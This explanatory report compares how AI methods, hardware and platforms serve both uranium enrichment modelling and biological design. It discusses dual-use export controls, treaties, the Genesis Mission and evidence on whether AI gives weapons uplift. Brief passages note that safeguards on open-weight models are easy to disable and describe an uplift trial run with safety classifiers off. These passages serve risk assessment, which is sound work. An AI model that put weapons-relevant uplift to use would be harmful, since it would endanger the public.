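# AI in Uranium Enrichment Modelling and Biological Design: Shared Methods, Export Controls and Treaties

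## Enrichment, biological design and dual use

Uranium enrichment is an industrial process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel and, if carried further, into material for a nuclear weapon. Biological design uses computers to work out new proteins, genes or genomes before anyone makes them in a laboratory. The two sciences have little in common, but both now use artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the same computers, mathematical methods and general-purpose AI models help with both. Governments regulate both fields because they could lead to weapons, and mostly wrote the rules for one kind of weapon at a time. It is often unclear how those rules apply to AI that works in both fields.

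### Enrichment and why inspectors watch it

Natural uranium is a mix of isotopes, which are versions of the same element that differ slightly in weight. Nearly all of it is uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which splits more readily and can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share over many stages, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges.

The product depends on how far the operator enriches the uranium. WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026), an Associated Press article, gives the usual concentrations of uranium-235: up to 5 percent for reactors that generate electricity, up to 20 percent for research reactors, and above 90 percent for weapons-grade material. Policy classifies uranium enriched to less than 20 percent as low-enriched and uranium at or above 20 percent as highly enriched. A small amount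 of highly enriched uranium has legitimate uses in research and medicine.

Ordinary reactor fuel poses little weapons threat itself. The lower the enrichment, the more material a chain reaction needs, and the quantity quickly becomes impractical for a weapon, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US policy organisation. The concern is the plant that made the fuel, because the same process can also produce weapons-grade uranium. The early stages of enrichment take the most work because that is when there is the most uranium-238 to remove, the nuclear security specialist Sébastien Philippe told the Associated Press. A country with a stock of partly enriched uranium has therefore already done much of the work needed to make weapons-grade material, whatever it originally wanted the stock for.

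Mining uranium or pressing it into pellets raises less concern than enrichment because neither changes its mix of isotopes. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) identifies enrichment and reprocessing as the stages of the fuel cycle most sensitive for proliferation, meaning the spread or growth of nuclear arsenals. Reprocessing is the chemical recovery of plutonium and uranium from spent fuel. Building a working weapon is also a hard engineering problem, but it can't be done without the material from one of these stages.

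The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) leaves its parties free to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so a declared enrichment plant can be lawful. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the purpose is peaceful through inspections and material accounting, called IAEA safeguards. The IAEA (2022) glossary of safeguards terms describes their aim under the treaty as preventing the diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful purposes to weapons.

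Iran is the current example of how much depends on inspectors' access. It declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, the day Israel began a bombing campaign that the United States later joined. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential November 2026 report in which the agency told member states that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material.

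### What enrichment modelling is for

Enrichment modelling is the use of computer calculations to help plan, run or inspect enrichment plants. Much of it is routine. Electricity companies use it to estimate how much fuel their reactors will need over the coming years and how much natural uranium to buy for that fuel. Plant operators use it to forecast output, save electricity and detect failing machines before they break. Inspectors use it to compare what a plant should have produced with what its operator has declared, and they ask about any gap.

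Arms-control analysts, who usually have no access to the plant, estimate what a country could do with its reported stockpiles. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Associated Press in 2025 that Iran's stockpile could allow it to build as many as ten nuclear bombs if it decided to weaponize the material, but that this did not mean it had one. The IAEA puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 percent at 441 kilograms. In a report from early 2026, also covered by WTOP, the agency said it could not verify the size of the stockpile at the bombed sites. Better software would do little to improve such an estimate, because its weak point is the stockpile figure used as input.

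He and Degtyarev sort the industrial uses of AI into three groups. In anomaly detection, an algorithm learns what normal readings look like and raises an alarm when new readings depart from them. In automated optimisation, it tests many combinations of settings in simulation and picks the best. In automated discovery, the most ambitious group, the system works out its own route to a solution. They argue that all three could make the production of nuclear material cheaper, safer and more efficient, and that this would help a covert weapons programme as well as a civilian one.

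Most of the article's examples come from outside the nuclear industry: pumps, racing cars, computer chips and the time an airliner spends at the gate. It predicts that such tools will work in nuclear plants if data from the plant's own machines and systems are available. That is a demanding condition, because operators have strong reasons to keep those data to themselves. The article found few applications of automated discovery that were ready for nuclear use, even in feasibility research. It dates from 2023, and AI has changed a lot since then, so it is better evidence of what kinds of help are possible than of how much help anyone gets today. Inspection was further along even then, because the IAEA was already using AI techniques to categorise data, detect changes and process text.

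AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is one of He and Degtyarev's examples of automated discovery that has already changed a science.

### Biological design tools and general-purpose models

A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape of a single protein by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold2 predicts it from the sequence of the chain. RFdiffusion proposes new proteins that may not exist in nature. Both are biological design tools, which are specialist AI models that learn from biological data and then predict or propose proteins, genes or genomes. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) also classes AlphaMissense as one, describing it as a genetic modification tool.

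Protein design tools narrow the search for useful proteins. Many laundry detergents, for example, contain enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and a manufacturer might want one that breaks down food stains in cold water. There are far more possible protein chains than any laboratory could test, but a design tool trained on known proteins can suggest a few dozen candidates worth making. The laboratory makes them, measures how well they clean, and uses the results to choose the next batch. Drug developers use much the same process to find a protein that attaches to a diseased cell, and vaccine developers use the tools to look for stable proteins that will teach the immune system what to recognise.

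The tools therefore reduce the number of experiments needed but do not eliminate them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the Congressional Research Service tells members of the US Congress that someone has to physically make and evaluate an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it has practical value. Moulange and colleagues reported in 2023 that several AI-designed molecules were already in early clinical trials. This shows that the tools can produce candidates good enough to test in people, but not that those candidates become medicines.

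General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and similar services, learn from enormous collections of text and computer code. They answer questions in ordinary language on subjects such as chemistry, tax law and programming. A biologist using a design tool instead typically supplies a protein sequence or a set of requirements and gets back a structure or another sequence.

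The two also differ greatly in scale. Moulange and colleagues compared RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, with GPT-4, then the most capable language model. RoseTTAFold has 130 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Its training took four weeks on eight graphics processors and would have cost about $10,000 at the time. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters and cost about $63 million to train. Both kinds of model have grown since, but the gap meant that a university group could build a serious design tool, while a frontier language model required a very rich company. Academic laboratories and start-ups around the world make biological design tools, and they often publish the model weights (the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, make up a working model) for anyone to download.

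The line between general-purpose models and design tools is less sharp in day-to-day research. A scientist can ask a general-purpose model to write the code that runs a design tool, or to explain the output. The Congressional Research Service also describes automated laboratories that run experiments with little or no human involvement, and "AI scientists" that might devise experiments without being asked. The distinction still matters because a protein-folding model is of no use for forecasting demand for reactor fuel, while a general-purpose model might well help with the programming in both cases.

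That breadth is one reason why AI policy tends to group very different weapons together as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Not all companies follow this convention. According to the Congressional Research Service, the risk framework that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in May 2026 puts all CBRN risks in one category. A policy proposal that its competitor Anthropic released a month later has a category for biological weapons but none for nuclear ones.

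### Two meanings of dual use

People in both fields call their technology "dual use", and they often mean different things by it.

Machiko Kanetake, writing about export control, notes that a golf club can be sporting equipment or a bludgeon, depending on who is holding it. Export law applies the term "dual use" more narrowly, to items that serve both civilian and military purposes, and golf clubs have little military use.

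Legal definitions share this core but differ in scope. In the United States, *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, a provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations, describes a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, military affairs or weapons of mass destruction. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls* gives the European Union's definition as items that can have both civil and military purposes, expressly including software and technology. In export law, "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so instructions can be controlled just as a machine can. China's definition is wider still. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) also covers services, technical data and anything civilian that contributes to "military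 potential".

Life-science policy defines dual use by the potential for misuse. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies "dual-use" to knowledge, methods, products and technologies that come out of peaceful research and that someone, military or civilian, could appropriate for harmful purposes. This test is broad enough that, applied to sporting goods, it would easily cover a golf club.

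Almost anything can be misused, so the WHO framework has a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", for peaceful research that someone could easily misapply to do harm with little or no modification. Military use is also not always misuse. For example, navigation equipment is among the categories on the EU's control list, but an allied air force that buys some is not misusing it. *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, distinguishes the civilian/military sense of "dual use" from the benign/malign sense and warns that the two do not overlap in any obvious way.

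The U.S. government recently changed its vocabulary for life-science research. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, replaced the earlier federal policies on dual-use research of concern. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, roughly meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously damage society. It also replaces a list-based approach with one based on risk. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), published that February, uses the older "dual-use" wording throughout.

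The US policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government regards as a concern. The policy does apply when a research proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent in the ways it covers. Export regulations continue as before, and they can control software in its own right. The people who review experiments and the people who license exports may therefore disagree about whether the same program falls within their remit.

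The vocabulary comes from two systems of control. Under the first, export licensing, a government publishes a control list of goods, software and technology, and exporters need a licence to send any of them abroad. The government can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or suspects that it will go into a weapon.

Treaties bind states rather than exporters. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons for all its parties but has no equivalent inspectorate.

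To apply export controls or treaties to AI, an official has to identify something specific, such as an item leaving the country or an activity that a state has promised to give up. "The AI" is too vague because it could mean a rack of processors, a textbook mathematical technique, or a particular trained model. The claim that the same AI serves both uranium enrichment and biological design is therefore unclear unless we know which of these the two fields share.

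## What the two fields share

Enrichment modelling and biological design could overlap at five levels: computing hardware, general mathematical methods, specialist trained models, general-purpose models, and the research platforms that combine them. The overlap is large in hardware and mathematics but very small in specialist models. The overlap in general-purpose models is harder to judge, because the same model can help in both fields without being equally good at both.

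Most published analysis treats the nuclear and biological cases separately. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, consider only the nuclear case, and Moulange and colleagues consider only biological tools. A paper by He and Degtyarev has one sentence extending its findings about nuclear material to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, without arguing for it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, discuss a US science programme that covers both fields, but they use biology as their example and give nuclear science a single sentence. A comparison of the two fields therefore has to combine evidence from separate work on each, and much of the nuclear evidence concerns reactors or warheads rather than enrichment.

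### Computing hardware

El Capitan is a $600 million supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. It is used mainly for classified work on the US nuclear weapons stockpile, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). Before it switched to national security work, researchers used it to predict the structures of more than 41 million proteins. LLNL's *Record-Breaking Protein-Folding Workflow* (2025) reports that the predictions helped to develop OpenFold3, an open-source alternative to the latest version of AlphaFold.

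The protein work also made El Capitan better for nuclear weapons work. It put the new machine under heavy load and exposed hardware bottlenecks. According to LLNL, the fixes benefited all the computing done for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, including both traditional simulations and machine learning. The team also tuned the protein software to the machine's processors, and it ran 17 times faster than the original version. Some of those improvements, such as better memory management, can help any large program, but others are specific to OpenFold and help only with predicting protein structures.

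NNSA (2026) announced in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) in New Mexico. Both will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. LANL plans to use Vision for unclassified projects, including nuclear science and biomedical research, and expects its AI capabilities to be similar to Mission's. The two machines should be operating in 2027 and 2028, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA announces new supercomputer plans for Los Alamos* (2026).

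Researchers may have access to one supercomputer but not to another with similar hardware. Tuolumne is smaller than El Capitan and has a similar design, but it handles unclassified work, so a biologist might use it for years without ever being allowed to use El Capitan. Traditional simulations and AI can also suit different processors. Simulations keep many digits in each number because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, while AI can usually work with fewer digits and run faster. Darío Gil, a senior Energy Department official, wants AI supercomputers that complement the department's high-precision simulation machines, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

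Both fields also do plenty of work that needs no supercomputer. An electricity company can forecast its fuel purchases on an office computer, and RoseTTAFold's developers trained it on modest equipment. The two fields' hardware does overlap, but people can also use the same processors to forecast the weather or animate a film, so a purchase reveals little about what the buyer wants to calculate.

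### Mathematical methods

Both fields can use random sampling to estimate quantities that are too uncertain or complicated to calculate directly. An electricity company that doesn't know exactly when each of its reactors will need repairs can simulate thousands of possible years at random and calculate how much fuel each would require. A biologist can use the same technique to estimate how far a laboratory measurement might be from the true value. In both cases, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

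Optimisation is the search for the inputs that give the best score within set limits. An electricity company might look for the cheapest purchasing plan that never leaves it short of fuel. A detergent manufacturer might look for the most heat-resistant enzyme that still removes stains. Their scores and limits differ, but both could use the same search program.

A surrogate model makes such a search practical when each candidate takes a long time to check. For example, an aircraft company might want a wing with less drag and describe each possible shape with ten numbers. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If a full airflow simulation takes ten hours, simulating 20,000 shapes would take 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years on one computer.

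Instead, the engineers simulate 300 varied shapes and train a surrogate to predict drag from the ten numbers. The surrogate needs a tenth of a second per shape, so it gets through all 20,000 in a little over half an hour. The search then goes round a loop:

1. An optimisation program proposes shapes.
2. The surrogate predicts their drag.
3. The engineers test the 20 most promising shapes with the full simulation.
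4. They add the results to the training data and update the surrogate.

After five rounds they have run 400 full simulations, which take 4,000 hours, or 2 percent of the original total. For N candidates, n starting simulations and r rounds of k tests each, the saving is roughly N / (n + rk), which here is 20,000 / (300 + 5 × 20), or fiftyfold. The formula leaves out the surrogate's running time, which is small enough to ignore.

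The testing step matters because the surrogate will be wrong about some shapes. If the engineers took the shape with the lowest predicted drag, they would tend to pick one whose drag the model had underestimated. The full simulation catches these mistakes. Engineers often also test a few shapes for which the surrogate's predictions are very uncertain, since those results improve it the most. Even so, they never simulate 19,600 of the shapes, and the best wing might be among them.

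Now suppose a detergent manufacturer wants an enzyme that survives a hot wash. The enzyme is a chain of 300 amino acids, the small molecules that make up a protein, and each position could hold any of 19 alternatives. That gives 5,700 ways to make one change and about 16 million ways to make two. The manufacturer has no simulation it trusts, so testing a variant means making it and measuring how well it works after heating, which costs $100. It tests 300 variants, trains a surrogate, and runs five rounds of 20 tests, as the aircraft company did.

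| | Wing | Detergent enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the surrogate | Ten numbers | A chain of 300 amino acids |
| Prediction | Drag | Performance after heating |
| Full test | Ten-hour simulation | $100 laboratory measurement |
| Number of candidates | 20,000 | About 16 million |
| Cost of testing all of them | 200,000 hours | About $1.6 billion |
| Cost of 400 tests | 4,000 hours | $40,000 |

The same programmer could set up both searches and reuse most of the code, but not the data or the trained surrogate. The wing model takes ten numbers as input and cannot process a chain of amino acids. In the enzyme search, the manufacturer also has to repeat some tests before it can trust the results, because laboratory measurements vary, whereas a simulation normally gives the same result each time.

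LLNL uses a loop like this to design antibodies, the proteins that help the immune system recognise an infection. Machine learning models predict the properties of possible designs, and researchers then test the most promising ones in the laboratory (LLNL, 2025). Surrogate models are at least as common in energy research. In its list of scientific challenges for AI, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* proposes surrogates for nuclear reactors, fusion, water supplies and underground energy. It also proposes automated loops of prediction and experiment for materials and biology. Because surrogate models have so many ordinary uses, using one is not a sign that someone is working on a weapon.

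### AI in the enrichment industry

The three classes of industrial AI that He and Degtyarev distinguished in 2023 (anomaly detection, automated optimisation and automated discovery) draw on methods like these. The wing search is an example of optimisation. He and Degtyarev thought discovery had the most potential to change the production of nuclear material, although it was then at an early stage in nuclear science.

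Discovery came early in biology, in large part because of public data. Brookhaven National Laboratory, another Energy Department laboratory, began the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, points out that AlphaFold was trained on that collection. Operators of enrichment plants publish nothing comparable. He and Degtyarev are probably right that their three classes also fit biological production, but progress in one field is a poor guide to progress in the other when so much more data is public in biology.

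On March 12, 2026, Centrus Energy, the only US-owned company that enriches uranium, announced an agreement with Palantir for fairly ordinary business software. Centrus is expanding its plant in Piketon, Ohio. Centrus Energy's *Centrus Partners with Palantir to Drive Cost Savings and Unlock Operational Efficiencies* (2026) lists the planned uses of Palantir's AI tools as project controls, engineering, manufacturing, supply chains and regulatory compliance. The software will also connect separate computer systems, some of them classified.

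The companies said they had found nearly $300 million in potential savings since late January. This is their own estimate of what they might save, so it doesn't yet show how well the software works. At a Palantir event, Patrick Brown, a senior vice president at Centrus, gave a more practical reason for the agreement, saying, "Our paper-based processes were too slow" (Camacho, 2026, *Centrus and Palantir partner on US uranium enrichment*).

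Apart from "engineering", which could cover a lot, the list concerns building a large plant on time and tracking parts and paperwork. A drug company building a factory would want much the same help. The agreement is good evidence that an enrichment company finds commercial AI useful, but not that AI has found a better way to enrich uranium, and Centrus doesn't claim that it has.

### Specialist trained models

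A model's architecture, the general plan of its calculation, can often be used in more than one field. Language models and AlphaFold both use attention, a technique that helps a model identify which parts of its input affect one another. Attention might connect a pronoun to a name in a sentence, or two distant parts of a protein chain that end up side by side when the protein folds.

Model weights rarely transfer between fields because they depend on the training data. LLNL used El Capitan to produce 41 million protein structures because experiments had not supplied enough examples to train a modern protein model. It used an existing model's predictions as the extra training data, a technique called distillation. An engineer could use distillation to train a model of a power station, but would have no use for the protein structures.

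The Energy Department's challenges show the same division. One is to build a model for cleaning up radioactive waste, which would be trained on more than 30 years of operating records. Another is to build models of living things, which would be trained on genetic sequences, protein structures and images of cells. Different agencies hold these data. The health department runs some of the most comprehensive collections of DNA and protein data, while the waste records come from a few unusual plants that the Energy Department designed and operated.

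Models of basic physics and chemistry are the most likely exceptions. A model that predicts the forces between atoms might be useful for studying both metals and medicines, although each use would usually require further training on suitable examples.

### General-purpose models and agents

Both fields can use the same general-purpose model without retraining it, most obviously for help with programming. An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps using other software, can do more by running the program, reading the results and trying again.

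Allison and Herzog offer the most direct argument that such models will also become good at weapons-relevant science, even if nobody trains them for it. It has four premises:

1. Developers mostly build specialised AI where an industry wants it, so there is little commercial reason to build AI for making weapons.
2. Language models serve many kinds of customer, and companies earn more if their models are good at all of mathematics, programming and science.
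3. The abilities that a model acquires for ordinary customers carry over to weapons-relevant science.
4. States that want nuclear weapons can make use of those abilities, because commercial AI is widespread and many people already know how to use it.

If all four are true, the lack of a market for weapons AI offers little protection.

The claim about specialised AI gives too little weight to governments as customers. Allison and Herzog use a model for optimising reactor cores as an example of one that is unlikely to appear if no industry needs it. A year later, the Energy Department was proposing surrogate models, AI agents and other tools to help design and run reactors, with the aim of bringing them into service at least twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half. The claim is weaker still in biology, because drug companies have an obvious use for specialised tools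 and universities often build them without a customer. The conclusion still holds, but useful specialised models can appear alongside general-purpose ones.

Commercial pressure is pushing AI towards science. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and other companies have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a consortium that supports the US government's scientific challenges. According to Nextgov, Gil has named frontier models tailored to science as one of the results on which the government's programme should be judged. Allison and Herzog cautioned in 2025 that models often had narrow expertise and could be less reliable than human researchers. General-purpose models have since become much better at mathematics and programming, so the caution now carries less weight.

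The main question is whether abilities carry over from ordinary science to weapons-relevant science. Allison and Herzog write that a model for spreadsheets or drug discovery "inherits latent competence" in weapons-relevant engineering, but they give little evidence of how much. Mathematics and programming should carry over well, because the same equations and code can be used in almost any field. A model should do worse where the work depends on facts found only in secret records or in the habits of experienced technicians, because it has had no chance to learn them.

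The Institute for Progress found that the government's challenges, as described, call for more than off-the-shelf language models, and that many would need purpose-built ones. This is evidence against the idea that a general-purpose model automatically masters every science, but it doesn't settle whether such a model could help build weapons. The challenges aim to advance the frontier of research, whereas a country seeking its first nuclear weapon would be trying to repeat what others did decades ago. The distinction between general-purpose and specialist models also matters less with agents, because a general-purpose model may be able to run a specialist model that has abilities it lacks.

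The argument also works differently in biology, which Allison and Herzog do not discuss. Drug companies pay for help with biology, so AI companies have a direct reason to make their models good at it. Competence in nuclear weapons science would mostly be a by-product of other training. General-purpose models are therefore likely to be stronger in biology than in the sensitive parts of nuclear engineering, even if the commercial pressure behind both is the same.

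Researchers also disagree about whether states could use such help. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery (2025), who suggests that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Complexity, weak institutions and a shortage of practical know-how slowed states down in earlier cases that depended more on hardware. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that states will probably already have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations.

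The comparison is only partly convincing. A racing pilot already has most of the skills needed to fly a military drone, but someone who is good at using a chatbot may know nothing about running a nuclear plant. Centrus had proven technology and lawful access to its own data, yet it still went to an outside company for help organising that data. However, the two companies took less than two months to identify the savings they announced. A covert programme would find it harder to hire such a contractor, though it could still use widely available software.

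The premises therefore best support a modest conclusion. Commercial pressure produces models that can help both fields with mathematics, programming and published science, but the argument doesn't establish that these models have the full expertise needed for a weapon of either kind. Allison and Herzog accept that materials and production capacity would limit even a state with superintelligent design help, so the index they use to compare concealment with detection includes a ceiling.

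### Research platforms

A research platform combines computers, data, models and sometimes laboratories in one system. An ambitious current example is the American Science and Security Platform, part of the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to apply AI to science. In the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, November 2025), President Trump directed the Department of Energy to establish the platform. It is to include supercomputers, AI agents, simulation and optimisation tools, datasets, automated experiments, and foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) for particular sciences.

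In July 2026 the programme expanded beyond the Energy Department. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from more than 15 federal agencies, which will use the shared platform to work on national challenges. For one challenge, five departments and agencies will combine biological data, AI models and automated laboratories to predict how living things behave. For another, the defence and energy departments will use simulations and AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. The Energy Department hopes to cut development time from years to months, with human experts guiding the work.

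None of the listed challenges is devoted to uranium enrichment. The nuclear energy challenge is about reactors, and another challenge would organise information about the whole nuclear fuel cycle to help analysts spot signs of secret weapons programmes. The Genesis Mission is therefore strong evidence that one platform can serve both biology and nuclear weapons work, but weaker evidence about enrichment modelling.

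The two fields will share some management and expertise as well as the computers. According to a Department of Energy fact sheet, the department's offices and NNSA form joint teams with shared governance and common standards. The challenge on detecting biological threats cites NNSA's experience of using AI where mistakes can have very serious consequences. Such experience, for example in checking a model before relying on it, could help a biologist who never sees nuclear data.

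Data can remain separate on a shared machine. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, for example, keeps copies of military veterans' health and genetic records in a secure part of its computer system, which has access to the Frontier supercomputer. Researchers have used it to study cancer and suicide prevention. Permission to use Frontier for another purpose would not entitle anyone to read the records. The executive order requires similar safeguards across Genesis, including strict user vetting and compliance with classification, privacy and export-control rules.

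The White House announced 278 projects in July, and the total had reached 297 by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). It is less clear how unified the platform has become. The department's *The Genesis Mission Platform* presents it as a single, coordinated system. The Institute for Progress, writing before the department had announced its first awards for the challenges, said the cloud service intended to unify it had not yet been built. It also said the department had not decided whether the platform was mainly for the challenges or for scientists in general, and warned that doing both at once would be difficult.

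That choice affects who will be able to use biological and nuclear tools side by side. Sokhansanj and Arnold noted that the executive order left open who could have access and how the government would vet them. They expected the early users to be federal researchers and a small group of partners, who would be fairly easy to supervise. A private scientist who combined a federal model with experiments in an independent laboratory would be harder to supervise. Companies and universities can also build their own platforms from similar data, models and automated laboratories, and some of these platforms may be entirely outside federal oversight.

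## Materials, skills and what AI assistance changes

The same mathematical method can pose different risks in two fields, because calculation is only a small part of what a weapon requires. A nuclear weapon needs material that very few facilities can produce. The materials for a biological weapon are more widely available, so more depends on laboratory skill.

### From a calculation to a weapon

A would-be bomb-maker with flawless calculations from an AI model would still need enriched uranium. They would have to steal it from a guarded site or build an enrichment plant, which takes specialised equipment, many skilled people and usually years of work. Plants are also hard to hide. Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that a building full of centrifuges gives off heat regardless of how the machines were made. That heat helped analysts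 identify a probable secret enrichment site at Kangson in North Korea.

Inspectors can miss nuclear activity even when it is hard to hide. Before 1991 Iraq ran an extensive secret nuclear programme that IAEA safeguards largely missed, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where Iran's declared plant at Isfahan is.

Outsiders have fewer signs to look for in biological work than in nuclear work, because vaccine companies and universities use much of the same equipment and buy from the same suppliers as a weapons programme would. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, describe biological weapons development as "far more enmeshed with commercial sectors" than nuclear weapons development. Skill is therefore a larger part of the barrier. Living material is unpredictable, and a beginner can follow written instructions, fail and not know why. Even after success in the laboratory,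 producing and delivering a weapon pose further technical problems.

Bajema and Zarka spent a year surveying and interviewing experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They chose experts who advise governments because most of the existing literature was speculative. They concluded that AI would make nuclear weapons work more efficient but not much more accessible. In biology, they expected AI to bring new efficiencies but leave the existing hurdles in place. Their findings are informed opinion rather than measurement, and they date from September 2025, before the current models.

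Much of their argument concerns access to data. Machine learning needs relevant examples, and good data on weapons work are scarce, secret or privately held. States with their own records and specialists therefore have the most to gain from custom AI. A small group using a public chatbot may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one stated confidently. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has similarly questioned whether chatbots have any real nuclear capability.

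Allison and Herzog argue that general scientific competence carries over to weapons work. This is the usual reply, but it answers only part of the objection. Public testing is unlikely to resolve the question soon, because a realistic test would probably require classified information.

Bajema and Zarka also complain that many assessments consider what people could do but ignore what they want to do. Several of their experts thought analysts expected too much originality from attackers, who have mostly stuck to methods they already knew. Conventional weapons are also much easier to obtain and control. These are good reasons not to treat every new AI capability as an equal increase in risk. But intentions can change with capabilities. Allison and Herzog point out that a government that had dismissed a nuclear weapon as too difficult might reconsider if the work became easier.

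### Nuclear material as the main bottleneck

The January 2026 *Research Update* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, concluded that the main obstacle for a would-be attacker is getting suitable nuclear material rather than acquiring dangerous knowledge. It suggested that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites might therefore be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do. In biology and chemistry, by contrast, it is easier to identify specific knowledge that is harmful in itself.

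The Forum reached this view after working with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a non-governmental organisation, and says the two held a series of virtual and in-person workshops in 2025. The center's own report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025), describes only two virtual meetings, in July and October, and a number of consultations with experts from both fields. The Forum funded the workshops, although Lackner and Kara present their paper as independent research. Both reports draw on the same discussions, so their agreement adds little support for the Forum's view.

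The idea that material is the bottleneck also long predates the workshops. Lackner and Kara present it as the general view among specialists and cite an article from 2006. The workshop participants mostly started from this view and asked whether AI could help someone get past the security around nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear site.

They thought AI would help an attacker most with gathering and combining large amounts of public information while choosing a target and planning. They expected it to speed up familiar kinds of attack more than create new ones. Some participants doubted that the latest models added much even to information gathering, since older software can also sift through large amounts of data. Lackner and Kara concluded that nuclear security professionals would have to do most of the work of reducing the risk, partly because users can easily disable the AI safeguards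 on models whose weights are public.

The Forum calls its findings preliminary, and they cover only the theft of civilian nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian sites. The organisers chose that scope because they could discuss it without classified information about weapons. The scope excludes governments that run their own enrichment programmes, the case that matters most for enrichment modelling.

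A thief has to find material that someone else has made, but a state with an enrichment plant can make its own. That state gets its material partly through knowledge of enrichment, so the distinction "material, not knowledge" is less useful. The plant is still a serious barrier, because software cannot enrich uranium without the machines. The Forum's finding is therefore convincing for terrorist groups, but it is much weaker evidence of how far AI could help a country that already has a plant and trained staff.

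### A trial of laboratory skill

Researchers can test biological skill more directly by giving volunteers harmless tasks that need similar techniques. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

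Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The developers' safety classifiers, which might otherwise have blocked some answers, were off. Everyone worked alone, with no scientific instruction from staff, and had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

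Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three of the trial's core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

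Some results suggested a moderate benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group was also further ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

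Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the idea of tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or by watching others and find hard to put into words. But the cell-growing task was supposed to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the internet group managed it. Some hands-on skills may be easier to learn from videos than experts had assumed.

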